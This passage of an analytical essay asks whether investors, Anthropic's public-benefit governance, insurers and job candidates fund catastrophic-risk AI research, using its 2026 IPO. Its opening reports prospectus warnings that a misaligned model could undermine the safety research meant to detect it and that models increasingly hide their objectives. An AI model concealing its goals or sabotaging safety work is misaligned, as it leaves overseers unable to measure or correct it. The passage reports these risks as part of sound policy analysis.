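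Nolan describes a more specific warning from Anthropic that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it, because Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research. Anthropic added that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

These disclosures don't show that investors demanded safety, because companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for not disclosing them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic (E in the terms used above). Even the company's candor counts as a risk, because people suing it could quote its public statements. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the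 costs to everyone else (D).

The warnings didn't stop investors from buying. Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83, for a total of $81 billion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). That valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the shares rose 17% on the first day.

People who explained the price mostly talked about other things:

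- Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, credits strong demand for Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code.
- Will Hobbs, an investment manager who thought the shares too expensive, told Krudy that he worried about the size of the market and whether Anthropic could keep competitors out.
- An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought investors should ask whether Anthropic could stand out through better products, relationships with businesses and "trusted performance", which is about reliability for customers.
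- PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing. It thought the prospectus could move the score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard.

PitchBook comes closest to putting a price on Anthropic's mission, and it evidently saw more room for bad news than for good.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, in its sales pitch, played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This suggests that Anthropic didn't expect investors to pay more for those sacrifices, since it would otherwise have had reason to emphasize them.

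Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it would delay training its next model. This is the best apparent evidence that investors value caution, but other news or ordinary swings in a newly listed stock probably explain most of the rise. Even at the offer price, a 15.9% rise adds about $240 billion to the company's value. For a lower risk of catastrophe to explain all of that, investors would have to have started the day expecting at least a 14% chance of losing everything, which is unlikely.

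Share prices are also a poor guide to beliefs about extinction. Investors who see a 10% chance of Anthropic going bankrupt should pay about 10% less for its shares, because they could put the money elsewhere. A 10% chance of human extinction gives them no such reason to pay less, because extinction would make all investments equally worthless. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan, and investors could agree with him and still pay $83 a share. Prices are more informative about disasters that some people would survive with money left to spend.

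Investors can still finance research they never asked for. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). At a company value of $1.75 trillion, 5% is worth $87.5 billion. If a reputation for safety raised the share price by 1%, the fund would gain $875 million. This could provide much more money for protecting outsiders than customers do, depending on how much of it goes to catastrophic-risk research rather than to causes such as medicine or education.

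Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This may make them less motivated by personal gain, but not necessarily less interested in a high share price, since a higher price would give them more to donate.

### Does Anthropic's structure protect its mission?

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors had to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that objection.

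Who does the balancing depends on the founders' company, with its 50.1% of the votes, and on the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The board has seven seats:

| Number of directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust |
| 3 | Shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control |

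According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could elect four directors before the IPO, though one of those seats was vacant. The founders now seem to have gained a veto over the trust's fourth choice, which would give it a majority.

All this gives Anthropic's leaders a lot of protection from investors. A Reuters report, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), describes the founders' company as insulating them from market forces. Outside shareholders couldn't vote to make Anthropic cut its catastrophic-risk research and spend the money on sales. But the leaders could also vote down a proposal from Levine to spend more on the research.

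The structure is harder to see as a promise, because hardly anybody can enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance these interests properly, even though the promise is mainly for the benefit of people outside the company whom a model might harm. The company must report periodically on how it has served those people, but Chakravorti notes that its disclosures describe effort rather than results.

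The trust could in theory act on the public's behalf, but Gadinis told Ortutay that it can't make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of directors. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes critics, including a former employee who doubted that the trust has any meaningful power. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said people either trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests or they don't. The trust agreement is not public.

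Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so even with more power it might not spend more on catastrophic-risk research than the founders do.

A board can also have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted, investors applied huge pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The people involved still dispute what the conflict was about, so it isn't a clear example of financial interests overriding safety.

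Anthropic's founders are in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was, because they run the company and control most of the votes. They still depend somewhat on investors' opinion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about ten times what the IPO raised. If Anthropic has to raise more money to meet them, a low share price would make that more expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not been public long enough for anyone to know.

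### Insurers

Car insurers fund IIHS's crash tests because milder crashes save them money. AI insurers could have a similar reason to fund safety research, but only if they covered the accidents that the research aims to prevent.

AI insurance so far mostly covers customers' everyday losses. In 2025, for instance, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses against costly mistakes by their chatbots. Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds these to a business's liability policy doesn't pay for certain kinds of harm caused by generative AI.

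Catastrophes are even harder to insure. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover one. An insurer's losses, like a shareholder's, are limited. If an insurer agrees to pay at most $10 billion, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe reduces its expected loss by $10 million, compared with up to $1.75 billion for Anthropic's shareholders. The insurer therefore has too little at stake to justify much research.

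*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* nevertheless makes a case for insurance, based on both what insurers do and what they stand to lose. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business. The company did not fund the research, but it might gain from the policy he recommends.

Trout notes that insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that knows someone else will pay has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by making customers pay part of each loss, charging careless companies more, inspecting customers, or refusing to cover those that don't follow safety rules. They sometimes also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

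Trout thinks insurers can do the least to improve prevention of small risks and of accidents that hurt a product's buyers, because customers and lawsuits already give companies a reason to prevent those. Insurers could help more with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a young company with optimistic founders may underestimate a disaster that has never happened, while an insurer that has to price the risk may not. Chatbot insurance is therefore growing in the area where Trout's theory implies insurers help least.

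Moral hazard is less of a concern here because insurance coverage limits are low. A developer that could lose $1.75 trillion won't become much more careless because an insurer would pay $10 billion of the loss.

But competing insurers might charge too little to win customers, or accept paperwork as proof of safety. Trout therefore wants a law that requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and encourages them to use a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The law would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because that company would in effect still bear the risk.

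In the American nuclear power industry, if an accident at one reactor costs more than its operator's insurance will pay, the law makes the operators of all the other reactors contribute. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely its rivals run their plants.

A mutual insurer could also pay for research without putting any developer at a disadvantage, because no member could save money by leaving the research to the others. American car insurers share the cost of IIHS in a similar way. If five developers each paid the mutual $200 million a year and it spent a tenth of that on shared research (all invented figures), the research would get $100 million a year.

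The biggest difficulty is setting premiums. Car insurers have millions of crashes to learn from, while an AI insurer would have to rely on the same guesses as anyone else trying to rate catastrophic risk. If it couldn't tell developers apart and charged them all the same premium, a developer would save no money by being careful. Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurer to appear without a mandate. Developers would then be paying for the research because the law required it rather than because of market demand.

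### Recruits who name a safety practice

Dario Amodei thinks staff are a better source of pressure. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of a responsible or positive practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

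He doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, so outsiders can't check the claim. Companies that lost candidates could confirm it, but they have little reason to admit copying Anthropic to hire people.

Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic attracts its rivals' staff. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the other way around. But they may have moved for better pay, valuable shares or the chance to work on a fast-growing product, and the ratio doesn't measure how OpenAI responded.

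The spread of safety frameworks is the most obvious example of rivals copying Anthropic, but recruitment isn't needed to explain it. Meta and 15 other companies promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks by February 2025, and Meta published its framework that month.

Jan Leike's move to Anthropic is a counterexample. He joined within weeks of publicly complaining about computing power at OpenAI, and few recruits could send a clearer message to a former employer. Yet there is no sign that OpenAI then provided the computing power it had promised. Amodei's method may work better for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a document, than for ones that use up a scarce resource.

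Staff have two advantages over customers as a source of demand for catastrophic-risk research. They see more of what a company does, so they can more easily judge the quality of its research. Many also chose the field because they worry about catastrophe, and most machine-learning researchers in the survey Trout cites wanted safety research to get more priority. Businesses choosing a model have shown much more interest in performance, price and the security of their own data than in catastrophic-risk research.

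Employees can in effect pay for safety by accepting lower salaries. If, hypothetically, 1,000 people each gave up $200,000 a year to work for a more careful developer, the developer would save $200 million a year, twice the cost of the hundred safety researchers in the earlier example. Nobody has published evidence that employees accept lower salaries for this reason.

But employees usually own shares in the company, so delays and lost sales can cost them money too. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI also shows that staff can use their power against a board trying to restrain a chief executive. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders will get a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right that these employees and the founders can overrule the trust, employees' votes could weaken Anthropic's safeguards as well as defend them.

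In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind. If the commitment had mattered much to job candidates, a smaller share of them should have accepted the company's offers that spring, especially for safety research. Anthropic could help test this by publishing its acceptance rates and the reasons candidates gave for declining.
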